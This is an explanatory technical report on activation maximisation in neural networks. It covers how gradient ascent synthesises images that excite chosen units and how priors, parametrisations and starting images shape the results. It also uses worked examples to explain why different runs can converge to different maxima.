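# Activation maximisation by gradient ascent: how pixel, generator-network and CPPN parametrisations shape the images

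## What activation maximisation is

Activation maximisation is a method for finding out what a part of an artificial neural network responds to. A researcher picks the part, starts from an arbitrary image, and has a computer alter the image in small steps that make the part respond more and more strongly. The final image is a clue to what the part detects. Many papers call this method feature visualisation.

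The idea behind activation maximisation comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat a series of pictures while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at a certain angle and place. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the method, starts from that experiment. Hubel and Wiesel had to search by trial and error, but anyone who has an artificial network's weights can calculate how to change an image so that a chosen neuron activates more strongly. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues posed this task in 2009.

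### The loop

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer uses weights learned in training to compute new numbers from the previous layer's output. The last layer gives one score for each class, such as "bell pepper" or "school bus".

A *unit* here is any part of the network whose response is a single number. It may be a neuron, a channel (one detector repeated at every position in the image), a class output, or a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer). The unit's *activation*, a(x), is its response to the image x. With the weights fixed, a(x) depends only on the pixels.

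The gradient of the activation with respect to the input, ∇a(x), is a list with one entry for every number in the image. Each entry gives the rate at which the activation would change if that number alone increased slightly. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the gradient has 150,528 entries. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes them all in one backward pass through the layers. Activation maximisation uses the gradient to change the image while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights.

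The loop is then short:

1. Choose a starting image x, often random noise.
2. Run x forward through the network and read off a(x).
3. Run backward through the network to get ∇a(x).
4. Take a step: x ← x + η∇a(x), where η is a small step size that people choose by trial.
5. Go back to step 2, until the activation passes some threshold or the allotted number of steps runs out.

For a small η, the new activation is roughly a(x) + η‖∇a(x)‖². The squared length of the gradient is never negative, so a small enough step increases the activation unless the gradient is zero.

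Activation maximisation can be applied to any kind of network that has a gradient. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran 1,000 steps of gradient ascent per image on three convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture, and on a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and mixes information among them. All four networks produced red-and-black spots for the "ladybug" output, though the transformer's images were generally more diffuse.

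### What to maximise

"The unit's response" still leaves a choice. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, the article that most later work builds on, list the usual objectives:

- A single neuron at one position. Only the patch of the image that feeds into that neuron affects the result.
- A whole channel, added up over all positions, so that the pattern can appear anywhere and often fills the picture. They used this for most of their images.
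- A whole layer, with the responses squared. This is the DeepDream objective of 2015, and it exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to.
- A class score (or logit), the number the network gives a class before converting scores into probabilities.
- A class probability, the number after that conversion.

Maximising a class's score differs from maximising its probability. Softmax converts scores to probabilities by setting the probability of class k to p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j), where the s_j are the scores. The gradient of log p_k is therefore ∇s_k − Σ_j p_j∇s_j. Because of the subtracted sum, gradient ascent can raise the probability by removing evidence for the other classes while adding little for class k. Zhu and Cangelosi maximise the score for this reason. Olah and colleagues also got better pictures from scores, but they were less sure why and suggested that softmax may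 be harder to optimise through.

Maximising the score also has a drawback. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that maximises the score for "hartebeest" can also strongly excite the unit for "impala", since the two antelopes look alike, and a neighbouring unit may even end up more active than the target. The score is therefore the right objective for finding what excites a unit, while the probability is better for finding what excites it more than its neighbours.

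### Why synthesise an image at all

An easier way to study a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. These are called the unit's dataset examples, and researchers commonly inspect the top nine.

A photograph contains many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues note that if a unit responds to a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch is responsible. Gradient ascent from noise adds a branch only if branch-like pixels raise the activation. Olah and colleagues' main argument for synthesis is that it separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. These causes are inside the network, so if a classifier has learned to count branches as evidence for birds, branches should appear in the image, and their presence reflects what the classifier has learned.

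Marking where a unit is most active in a dataset photograph does not always show what caused the response. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that in vision transformers the most active patch often accompanies a response without causing it, because the network has already mixed in information from other parts of the picture. One feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose.

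A collection of images also contains only what someone put into it, and what its images share can be hard to see. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) describes a feature in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose dataset examples have no object or texture in common. The images synthesised for this feature consistently showed strokes running from top left to bottom right, which made it possible to spot the same diagonal in the examples.

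Synthesis also loses information. A collection of dataset examples shows a unit's weak and middling responses as well as its strong ones, and it shows variety, whereas the optimisation loop tends to return one extreme case. Olah and colleagues give an example from the classifier GoogLeNet. A single synthesised image, with eyes and downward curves, suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. When they forced several images to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture seemed the better interpretation. Dataset examples then supported that interpretation; they included a spoon with roughly the colour and texture of a dog's coat.

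One problem with synthesised images is that they can show how a feature behaves far outside the range in which the model normally uses it. For the diagonal feature, the strongest synthesised image reached an activation of 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in the model's normal operation.

### Priors

If the loop optimises pixels directly without any other constraint, it mostly produces high-frequency noise, a fine speckle that activates the unit but doesn't look like anything to a person. Almost everyone therefore adds a *prior*, which is anything that favours some images over others regardless of the unit being maximised. Priors come in four forms, and most published methods combine several.

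With a penalty, the search maximises a(x) − R(x), where R(x) is large for unwanted kinds of image. Suppose a unit is just a weighted sum of the pixels, w·x. Its gradient is w everywhere, so without a penalty the search keeps adding w to the image and the activation grows without end. Subtracting λ‖x‖² gives a finite maximum at x = w/(2λ), which is a picture of the unit's weights. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) combines this penalty on large pixel values with one on total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle. Randomly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image before each step has a similar effect, because a pattern that works only in one exact alignment no longer activates the unit reliably.

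If the search adjusts numbers z instead of the pixel values, and a fixed map g turns z into the image x = g(z), then the search can only produce images in the range of g.

Gradient ascent changes a starting image step by step, so a plausible start tends to give a plausible result. Nguyen and colleagues describe starting from an average of real training images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski start from an image that the model generates with the target feature amplified, and without it every channel they tried collapsed into noise. Their starting image is more than a prior in the strict sense, because it depends on the unit and may already contain part of what the ascent is meant to find.

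A model that has learned the distribution of real images estimates p(x), the probability of an image x, and the search follows the gradients of both log p(x) and the activation. When the objective is the log-probability of a class given the image, adding log p(x) gives the log of the joint probability of image and class. The search then moves towards images that are typical of both photographs and the class.

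In 2017, Olah and colleagues arranged these options on a spectrum of increasing regularisation. It runs from no regularisation through penalties on high frequencies, robustness to random transformations, and learned priors to dataset examples, which amount to a prior so strong that it allows only existing pictures. Weakly regularised images can have little connection to the inputs the network receives in use. Stronger regularisation makes the images look realistic, but misleading correlations return, and it becomes hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the prior.

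*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) applies activation maximisation to a network that predicts brain activity from video, maximising the predicted activity of a whole brain region. Earlier work had usually relied on a learned image generator. With a generator, a face-shaped result for the brain's face area might reflect only the faces the generator had learned to produce, so Bladon and Bent avoided this second risk by not using one. Facial features still appeared for the face area from all five random starts.

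They call their method prior-free, which is a slight overstatement because it adjusts spatial frequencies on a coarse grid and penalises their energy. Neither choice is specific to faces, so the result is decent evidence that the facial features came from the network. The risk that comes with a weak prior remained. The predicted face-area response to their best image was about four times the response to a photograph of a face (0.339 against 0.080), and they interpreted the image as an adversarial "super-stimulus" rather than a typical face.

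### Three parametrisations

The map x = g(z) is called the parametrisation. The chain rule converts the gradient with respect to the image x into a gradient with respect to z, so the same gradient ascent loop works for any differentiable g. This report compares pixel, generator-network and CPPN parametrisations.

With *pixels*, z is the image itself and g does nothing. Every image is reachable, noise included.

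With a *generator network*, z is a short latent code and g is a network trained to turn such codes into realistic images. The search covers only images that the generator can produce.

With a *CPPN* (compositional pattern-producing network), g is a small network that takes a position in the image and returns the colour there. The search adjusts the network's weights, and running the network at every position produces the image.

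### Where the method is in use

Much of the classic work visualised single neurons and channels. But a single neuron often responds to unrelated things; Olah and colleagues show one that responds to cats, foxes and cars. Several recent papers apply activation maximisation to units that should respond to fewer unrelated things.

Activation maximisation can target a feature found by a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to express a layer's activations as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing. The autoencoder is differentiable, so the gradient passes from the feature through the original network to the image. When Flovik maximised a feature associated with golf balls in ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, circular shapes emerged from the noise, followed by the dimpled texture. Szokalski and Modrzejewski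 compared autoencoder features with raw channels of the same layer. One raw channel gave a mixture of eyes, paws, feathers and fur, while autoencoder features gave recognisable roses, cables and human figures. They judged the images by eye and examined only one layer of one model. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) applies the same approach to a network that processes images of patients' nerve cells.

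The other kind is the *concept vector*, a direction in activation space that is meant to represent a concept a person has named. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) obtained such vectors by training a simple classifier to separate a network's activations for images with and without a concept, such as a car. When they maximised the "car" vector, the image also showed road and vegetation. The classifier's accuracy would not have revealed this. Across 148 concepts, classifiers of this kind averaged 81%, and ones deliberately trained without any examples of the concept still reached 74%.

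In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) took their vectors from words. They recorded how Gemma 3 4B, a model that handles both text and images, represents a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer, and subtracted the average representation of 100 other words. They then searched for an image whose representation points in the same direction. GPT-5 guessed what each image showed. For vectors from the first layer, it recognised more than half of the animals and 70% of the seasons.

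The question used to measure these rates gave a hint by naming the category, and someone guessing among the four seasons would be right a quarter of the time. Without the hint, only the animals were reliably recognisable. Wybitul and colleagues treat the figures as a lower bound, because when a synthesis fails, the model may still have a visual counterpart for the word that the search missed.

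## Why the problem has many solutions

Gradient ascent on the same unit can produce different images when it starts from different noise. The usual explanation is that the problem is non-convex. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009), which introduced the method, correctly describes it that way. But non-convexity explains little by itself, because some non-convex problems have only one solution, and runs can also differ for reasons unrelated to separate peaks in the unit's activation. A few units simple enough to solve by hand help to distinguish these cases.

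### Convexity, local maxima and basins

A set of images is convex if it contains every blend of any two of its members: whenever x and y belong to it, so does (1−t)x + ty for every t between 0 and 1. A maximisation problem is convex when the permitted images form a convex set and the activation satisfies

a((1−t)x + ty) ≥ (1−t)a(x) + t·a(y)

for all permitted x and y. (Textbooks call such a function concave. The name "convex problem" comes from minimising −a, which is the same task.)

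A *local maximum* is an image for which no small permitted change can increase its activation. In a convex problem, every local maximum also has the highest activation of any permitted image. To see why, suppose x is a local maximum and some other permitted image y has a higher activation. By the inequality, mixing any amount of y into x raises the activation above a(x). A small enough amount changes x only slightly, so x cannot be a local maximum.

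Without the inequality, this argument fails, and there may be several local maxima of different heights. The *basin of attraction* of a local maximum is the set of starting images from which the ascent ends there. Basins depend on the search as well as on the unit. A large step can jump from one basin into another, and changing the parametrisation can move the borders between basins without moving the maxima. The examples below assume very small steps on the pixel values.

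### Why the image needs a bound

Without a limit on the image, a linear unit has no maximum, and deep classifiers have much the same problem. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any image, multiplying all the pixel values by a large enough number α brings the probability of some class arbitrarily close to 1. When α is large enough, each class score becomes a linear function of α, and the steepest score pulls further ahead of the others as α grows. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical weights in that linear region. It does not apply directly to real images, whose pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

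The problem must therefore include some limit on the image. One can either keep every pixel between 0 and 1 (a box constraint) or fix the norm ‖x‖, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, at a value ρ. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image after every step to the average norm of the examples in the dataset. For images of handwritten digits, they also tried keeping the pixels between 0 and 1, but got worse results.

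The best stimulus depends on which limit is placed on the image. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, studied simple models of visual cells at fixed norm and compared this with the fixed contrast that some physiologists use. A striped pattern can spread over a larger area at fixed contrast without getting fainter, but at fixed norm it has to dim as it spreads, so the best stimulus may be smaller.

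### A linear unit: one peak

Take a(x) = w·x with ‖x‖ = ρ. The activation equals ρ‖w‖cos φ, where φ is the angle between the image and the weights. It is largest at φ = 0, so the single maximum is

x* = ρw/‖w‖,

a picture of the weights at the permitted brightness. Every start leads there except the exact opposite, −x*, where the gradient has no component along the sphere of permitted images. Erhan and colleagues made the same observation about units in a network's first layer, whose best pattern is proportional to their filter.

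Strictly speaking, even this problem is non-convex, because a blend of two different images on the sphere has too small a norm to lie on it. Non-convexity therefore allows several solutions but does not guarantee them.

With the box constraint instead, the best image has a 1 at every pixel with a positive weight and a 0 at every pixel with a negative weight, however small the weight is, so a filter with soft gradations produces a hard-edged picture. If any pixels have zero weight, they can take any value, and the solution is no longer unique.

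### A quadratic unit: two opposite peaks

Now let a(x) = 3x₁² + x₂² on the unit circle. With x = (cos θ, sin θ), the activation is 2 + cos 2θ. Its maximum is 3, reached at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and it falls to 1 halfway between them. Gradient ascent ends at (1, 0) if it starts on the right half of the circle and at (−1, 0) if it starts on the left half.

The two solutions are negatives of each other. If zero stands for mid-grey, they look like a photograph and its negative, as expected for a unit that responds to an edge regardless of which side is bright. Erhan and colleagues suggested handling several optima by averaging them, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all. Averaging fails here because the mean of the two peaks is a uniform grey image with activation 0, lower than that of any image on the circle.

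The function can still have two peaks without perfect symmetry, though their heights then differ. For example, adding a linear term gives a(x) = 3x₁² + x₂² + x₁, with peaks of height 4 at (1, 0) and 2 at (−1, 0). The borders between the basins move to 104.5° on either side of the higher peak, so uniformly random starts reach it only 58% of the time, although it is twice as high as the other.

For this unit, the number of peaks also depends on the norm. On a circle of radius below 1/4, the lower peak disappears, and gradient ascent reaches the same image from every starting point except the one exactly opposite it. In general, according to Berkes and Wiskott, the linear term dominates at a small norm, so the best image resembles the linear weights, while the quadratic term dominates at a large norm.

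They also show that several local maxima need not make the best one hard to find. Any quadratic unit has the form

g(x) = ½xᵀHx + fᵀx + c,

where H is a symmetric matrix, f a vector and c a constant. When f is not zero, the best image of norm r generally has the form x = (λI − H)⁻¹f, with λ no smaller than the largest eigenvalue of H. The norm of this x shrinks steadily as λ grows, so a search over the single number λ finds the global maximum, with no random starts.

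### A phase-invariant unit: a ring of maxima

Complex cells in the visual cortex respond to stripes of a certain orientation almost regardless of where the light and dark bars fall. The standard description, the energy model, uses two striped filters that are identical except that the stripes of one are shifted by a quarter of a cycle. The model squares the response of each filter and adds the results:

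a(x) = (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)²,

where w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular vectors of length 1.

Any image splits into a part u in the plane of w₁ and w₂ and a part v perpendicular to that plane. The activation is simply ‖u‖². At fixed norm ρ it is largest when v = 0, which leaves

x = ρ(cos φ · w₁ + sin φ · w₂)

for *any* angle φ. All these images have activation ρ². They form a ring, and going round it slides the stripes sideways.

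The starting noise determines which point on the ring the loop reaches. The gradient is 2u, so each step lengthens u without turning it, and rescaling the image then shrinks v. The angle φ keeps its starting value throughout. Ten random starts therefore give ten different stripe positions, even though the unit has no separate peaks and all ten runs reach the global maximum.

What a researcher can learn from repeated runs depends on whether the maxima are isolated or connected. With a few isolated maxima, the results fall into a few kinds and begin to repeat, whereas with a connected set, such as a ring, each run adds another variant and counting distinct solutions is meaningless. Both the features the variants share and the ways they differ describe the unit.

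A perfect ring is a special case. Berkes and Wiskott point out that a quadratic unit's response falls in every direction from a maximum unless the linear term is zero and the two largest eigenvalues of H are equal. Learned units can come very close to a perfect ring. Berkes and Wiskott trained quadratic units on small patches of natural images, aiming for an output that changed slowly as the view moved, turned and zoomed. In one of these units, the two largest eigenvalues were 6.56 and 6.54, and shifting the stripes by a quarter of a cycle from their best position still left 99.6% of the maximum response. Changing the orientation reduced the response more, to below 80% after a 55° movement away from the best image.

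If we ignore that unit's small linear term, it has two true peaks joined by an almost level ridge. The ascent removes other patterns at a rate set by the gap between the largest eigenvalue and theirs. This gap is 1.84 for the third eigenvalue but only about 0.02 along the ridge, so a run climbs onto the ridge and then moves along it roughly a hundred times more slowly. A run of ordinary length stops close to where it first reached the ridge, and its result looks just like a point on a perfect ring.

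### Two facets: height and basin size

Some units respond to distinct kinds of image, or facets, which are the subject of *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016). Nguyen and colleagues mention a face detector in the classifier CaffeNet that responds to both human and lion faces. A minimal version has one facet along each axis of the unit circle:

a = max(cos θ, 0.8 sin θ).

The peaks have heights of 1 at θ = 0° and 0.8 at θ = 90°. The two expressions are equal where tan θ = 1/0.8, at θ = 51.3° and 231.3°. These angles are the borders of the basins. They are 180° apart, so uniformly random starts split evenly between the two peaks.

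The argument does not depend on the value 0.8. If the second facet had a height of 0.1, the border would still be a straight line through the centre of the circle, and half the starts would still end at the weaker facet. The same holds in any number of dimensions.

The share of runs that end at a given facet depends partly on how the researcher draws the starting noise. If every start contains some of both patterns, θ lies between 0° and 90°, and starts in 51.3 of those 90 degrees, or 57%, lead to the higher peak. If the second facet had a height of 0.1, the figure would be 94%.

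The higher peak can also have the smaller basin. If we replace the second facet with a more selective one, 5 sin θ − 3.8, it responds weakly until its pattern is strongly present and then rises steeply to 1.2. The ascent now reaches this higher peak only from starts between 59.5° and 180°, about a third of the circle, and all other starts lead to the peak of height 1. A researcher who ran the loop a few times and took the most frequent result as the unit's preferred image would probably choose the wrong one. Keeping the result with the highest activation would avoid this error if at least one run found the higher peak, but it would also hide the other facet.

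### Deep networks with ReLU units

Many image classifiers use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For any particular image, each ReLU neuron is either on or off. As long as this pattern of on and off stays the same, every layer only multiplies by fixed weights and adds constants, so the activation before any final softmax is

a(x) = v·x + c

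with a fixed vector v and a fixed number c. The space of images thus divides into pieces with flat sides, and crossing a side switches some neuron on or off. As Hein and colleagues explain, convolutions, skip connections, average pooling and max pooling all preserve this structure. The unit with two facets is a small example, since max(x₁, 0.8x₂) = 0.8x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − 0.8x₂).

Inside a piece the gradient is v everywhere. If v is not zero, a small step along v raises the activation, so no interior point can be a maximum. A strict maximum, where every small permitted change lowers the activation, can therefore lie only where pieces meet or at the bound on the image. Grigsby, Lindsey and Masden (2022) proved in *Local and global topological complexity measures of ReLU neural network functions* that the sides and edges of the pieces contain no maxima either, unless the activation is constant along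 them. An isolated maximum away from the bound must therefore be at a corner.

*Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling* (Perakis and Tsiourvas, 2022) uses the fact that, under a box constraint, the best input lies at a corner of some piece. In d dimensions, at least d conditions must hold at once at a corner. Each condition is either that a neuron's input is exactly zero or that a pixel is at its limit of 0 or 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels therefore needs at least 150,528 conditions. It seems unlikely that a thousand steps of gradient ascent would often satisfy all of them exactly.

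At fixed norm the bound is curved, so a maximum can lie on it within a single piece. The piece then behaves like a linear unit, with its maximum at x = ρv/‖v‖, provided that this image falls inside the piece. A penalty λ‖x‖² similarly puts the candidate at v/(2λ). In both cases the image is a scaled copy of v, the gradient of the activation at that image. Each piece has at most one such candidate, but the network may have an enormous number of pieces.

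Even small networks can have many local maxima. *Unsupervised Learning of the Set of Local Maxima* (2020) proves that, for any m points on a line, some network with one hidden layer of 2m ReLU neurons has a local maximum at each of them. The proof shows that such networks exist, but only experiments with random starts can show whether training on photographs tends to produce them.

There are also flat pieces, where v = 0. A flat piece higher than its surroundings is a plateau, the piecewise-linear counterpart of the ring. A run that starts on a low one gets stuck because it has no gradient to follow. Grigsby and colleagues showed that, in networks with random weights drawn symmetrically around zero, a given input falls in a flat piece with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of neurons in the last hidden layer. This lower bound is negligible for a wide layer, but if the last ReLU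 layer is just the unit under study, n = 1 and the probability is at least one half. Erhan and colleagues avoided getting stuck in this last case by maximising the unit's total input, before its nonlinearity.

### What gradient ascent guarantees

If the gradient of the activation a(x) changes by at most L per unit of distance, an ascent step of size η ≤ 1/L raises the activation by at least ½η‖∇a(x)‖². An activation with an upper limit cannot keep rising by a fixed amount, so the gradient must shrink towards zero as these steps are repeated. However, the ascent may be approaching a low peak, or lingering near a saddle point, where the activation is highest along some directions and lowest along others. A small gradient therefore doesn't show whether another image would produce a higher activation.

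ReLU networks lack even this guarantee, because the gradient doesn't shrink as the search nears a peak. For example, a(x) = −|x| has its maximum at 0 and a slope of +1 on one side and −1 on the other, so steps of a fixed size η eventually jump back and forth across the peak indefinitely. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same zigzag in a small network with two inputs. The steps first run in a straight line through one linear piece, then bounce between pieces, and one step lowers the output. Tong and colleagues conclude that the size of the gradient doesn't reliably show whether a point is a local maximum. Their algorithm instead keeps the best input so far and, after a set number of very small improvements, restarts from a slightly perturbed copy of it.

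Confirming a local maximum takes more work. At a corner, Perakis and Tsiourvas solve an exact optimisation problem over all the pieces that meet there, and stop only when none of them contains a better point. If k neurons have an input of exactly zero, up to 2ᵏ on-off patterns are possible. *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as that of Tong and colleagues, describes a rule that needs less computation, stopping when the next piece along the path offers no improvement. Exact methods can also search the whole network, but Perakis and Tsiourvas note that these scale poorly to large networks.

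The usual stopping rules for activation maximisation, including waiting until the activation has almost stopped rising, don't establish whether the final image is a local maximum or just the point where the ascent stopped.

Stopping early also produces different images, even for a linear unit with a single peak. If every run stops at 90% of the maximum, the final images all lie at an angle of 25.8° to the weights, since cos 25.8° = 0.9. The part of each image perpendicular to the weights has 44% of the total norm and is entirely leftover starting noise. Berkes and Wiskott give the general reason, which is that at fixed norm, an image of N numbers that is not a maximum or other stationary point lies on a surface of N − 2 dimensions along which the response stays constant. For the colour image above, that surface has 150,526 dimensions.

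When two runs disagree, the simplest check is to continue both with smaller steps and see whether the images converge. If they don't, one can record the activation along a path of constant norm between them. The activation stays level on the ring, while between the two opposite peaks of the quadratic unit it drops from 3 to 1 and then recovers. If it rises as soon as the path leaves one of the images, that image was not yet a local maximum. A drop is weaker evidence of separate peaks in a space of many dimensions than on a circle, because another path may avoid it.

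## What different random starts produce

In a 2009 report, Erhan and colleagues tested how much the starting noise matters. They used a deep belief net, which learns a probability distribution over images, and a stacked denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore images from corrupted copies. Both had three hidden layers, trained one at a time on unlabelled images. One dataset held 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, distorted versions of those in the standard MNIST collection. The other held 100,000 patches of natural images, each 12 by 12 pixels.

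For units in the second and third layers, Erhan and colleagues drew nine starting images, with every pixel chosen at random between 0 and 1. They ran gradient ascent at fixed norm until the activation had almost stopped rising. Most of the nine runs gave roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were close together. This surprised them, and they concluded that the response appeared to have a single peak (to be unimodal), though they said they might also have been "consistently lucky".

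### How much nine starts can show

Nine agreeing runs are weak evidence of a single peak. If another peak's basin contains a share p of the starts, all nine runs miss it with probability (1 − p)⁹, which is 39% for p = 10%. For nine runs to have a 95% chance of finding that peak, its basin must contain about 28% of the starts.

The random starts were also similar to one another. For pixels drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the average product of two independent pixels is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3, so the cosine of the angle between two starting images is about 3/4 and the angle is about 41°. Starts drawn symmetrically around zero would be about 90° apart. If one of the two opposite patterns preferred by the quadratic unit has a positive mean, the brightness shared by all the starts can put them all in the same basin, so that the negative image never appears.

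The type of network may explain the agreement too. The autoencoder's neurons use the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that is almost straight in its middle range. Erhan and colleagues derive the gradient of a second-layer unit:

∇a(x) = Σ_j v_j s_j(1 − s_j) w_j

Here s_j is the output of first-layer neuron j, w_j is that neuron's weights, and v_j is the weight of its connection to the unit. When s_j is near ½, the factor s_j(1 − s_j) stays near ¼, so the gradient points in almost the same direction for every image. This makes the unit nearly linear, and a linear unit has one peak.

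On larger patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the ascent no longer converged to a single image. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked earlier because digits and tiny patches are simple to model, and that it might be unrealistic to expect one simple picture of a high-layer unit for larger images. Even with digits, when they held a unit of the deep belief net at 1 and sampled images from the net, the samples seemed to fall into one or two kinds per unit. So the finding that different starts converge to a single image holds for small networks on small images, and there it rules out only fairly large competing basins.

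### Position, detail and facet

Later work moved to convolutional classifiers that take images a couple of hundred pixels wide, and the published findings on these seem to conflict. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) reports that the layout of the image differs each time, even for the same objective, with eyes, for instance, in different places. But the survey by Nguyen and colleagues states that different random starts often converge to similar results.

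Both can be true, because runs can differ in three ways:

- *Position*: the same pattern appears in another place or arrangement.
- *Fine detail*: the pattern and its place are the same, but the colours, small textures or leftover noise differ.
- *Facet*: the image shows another kind of thing, such as a shop front instead of rows of fruit.

Position varies so freely largely because the channel objective sums one detector's responses over all positions p, A(x) = Σ_p a_p(x). Shifting the whole image by one grid step of that layer moves every response to the neighbouring position and leaves the sum unchanged, apart from edge effects. Each maximum therefore belongs to a family of shifted copies with almost equal activation, like the ring of maxima of the phase-invariant unit. Detectors far apart also respond to different patches, so a pattern in one corner hardly affects a pattern in another,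 and each can form wherever the starting noise favoured it.

Maximising a single neuron at one position removes this freedom and can give a different impression of the unit. In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018), Cadena, Weis and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to a circular pattern at the top right of its patch, with rays pointing to the bottom left. When they maximised the response to every crop of a larger image, which is close to the channel objective, they got a field of slanted edges without the circle.

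For class outputs, the position of a feature in the image is only partly free to vary. In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) let only part of the last convolutional layer's 6-by-6 grid contribute to a class score. For "terrier", every part of the grid produced a dog's head. For "monastery", the top produced domes, the middle produced windows and the bottom produced doors.

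Fine detail can vary for reasons largely unrelated to separate peaks. Some of the variation is starting noise that the ascent never removed, and some barely changes the network's activations. Wei and colleagues show six images with different overall colours whose activations after the last convolutional layer differ by less than 1%. They made these images by starting from one photograph with its colour channels shuffled and matching the original photograph's activations. That task is not activation maximisation, but they also report unnatural colours in class images and attribute them to the same insensitivity to colour.

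Runs from an identical start can still produce different images. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), six runs per class used the same initial noise image and settings, but their images differed. Bladon and Bent also found that runs with identical seeds diverged, which they attribute to half-precision arithmetic on the graphics processor. The processor may add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, and many steps of ascent can magnify the difference. Anyone measuring the effect of the starting noise should therefore repeat one start several times and count only the variation beyond what those repeats show.

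The evidence that random starts keep returning the same facet is weaker than the survey's wording suggests. Nguyen and colleagues cite two papers for this claim. The first, the 2009 report, used small networks. The second, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, cites the 2009 report on random starts, and its own cases of convergence began from averaged photographs.

Wei and colleagues made a more direct but very small comparison. They switched off a random half of the neurons in two layers, repeated this with a second random selection, and ran each altered network from two random starts. The choice of neurons changed the object's pose, species, layout or scale, while the start had a smaller effect.

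One plausible reason why noise would favour one facet so consistently is that noise images differ pixel by pixel but are nearly identical at a large scale. In a 227-by-227 image with pixels drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average brightness of a quarter of the picture has a standard deviation of only about 0.25% of the full range. If two facets differ in overall colour and layout, as the inside of a cinema differs from its facade, hardly any random start will favour the less accessible one.

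The runs may also look alike because each image contains several facets. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* suggests that different areas of one image can develop towards different facets, so a "bell pepper" image may mix pieces of red and green peppers. Ten such mixtures would resemble one another more than ten images of single facets would. A unit that seems to have one preferred image may therefore have several, mixed together in every run.

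### Starting from averaged photographs

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* replaces the noise with a separate starting image for each facet. The network is CaffeNet, whose last three layers, fc6, fc7 and fc8, are fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives input from the whole layer below. The class scores are in fc8. For a class with about 1,300 training photographs, the procedure is:

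1. Run every photograph through the network and record its 4,096 activations in fc7.
2. Compress these to 50 numbers, then use t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together, to arrange the photographs on a flat map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run gradient ascent on the class score from each of the ten averages.

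The images varied in ways that those from random starts had not. Some images for "movie theater" showed rows of seats in front of a stage, and others showed the facade by day or by night. Those for "grocery store" showed produce, a scene with a cashier, or the shop seen from the car park. CaffeNet classified some of the produce images as "custard apple" or "fig" with more confidence than as "grocery store", which fits the training photographs, many of which show little besides fruit.

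The most direct evidence of basins in a large classifier comes from an experiment by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune. They took two training photographs from different clusters of one class, made eight blends between them, and ran the ascent from each blend. The resulting images usually showed one facet or the other and seldom combined both. For ostriches, they showed either large heads against a blue sky or whole birds on a grassy plain.

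However, the borders were not always where one would expect. For "fishing reel", one end of the series was a photograph of a distant fisherman, but ascent from it produced a close-up of a reel. The fisherman appeared only from the third image in the series onwards. Starts from stuffed or cut-open peppers ended at whole peppers. The paper suggests that the two facets may share too many details for the starting image to determine which one results, that the network may never have learned to connect stuffing with peppers, or that the whole-pepper facet may have a much larger basin.

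Gradient ascent can completely override its starting image, as the results for some hidden units show. For these units, the paper clustered the 1,000 validation images with the highest activations and started the ascent from cluster averages. One fc6 unit kept producing something like a turtle with goggles, even when the start was an average of human faces or of cars. Another produced a yellow dog from both a photocopier and a truck. The ascent does not override the start for most class outputs, which suggests that their facets are real local maxima, or at least regions that the ascent leaves slowly.

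The turtle unit also shows how the method can fail. The images that activated it most included turtles, divers, sharks, bells, faces and trucks, but the method produced no separate image for any of the last four. Either the unit responds to something they share, perhaps a round shape like a goggle, or the ascent reaches the same facet from every starting point. Two other techniques, which locate the part of a photograph that causes a response, did not settle which explanation is right.

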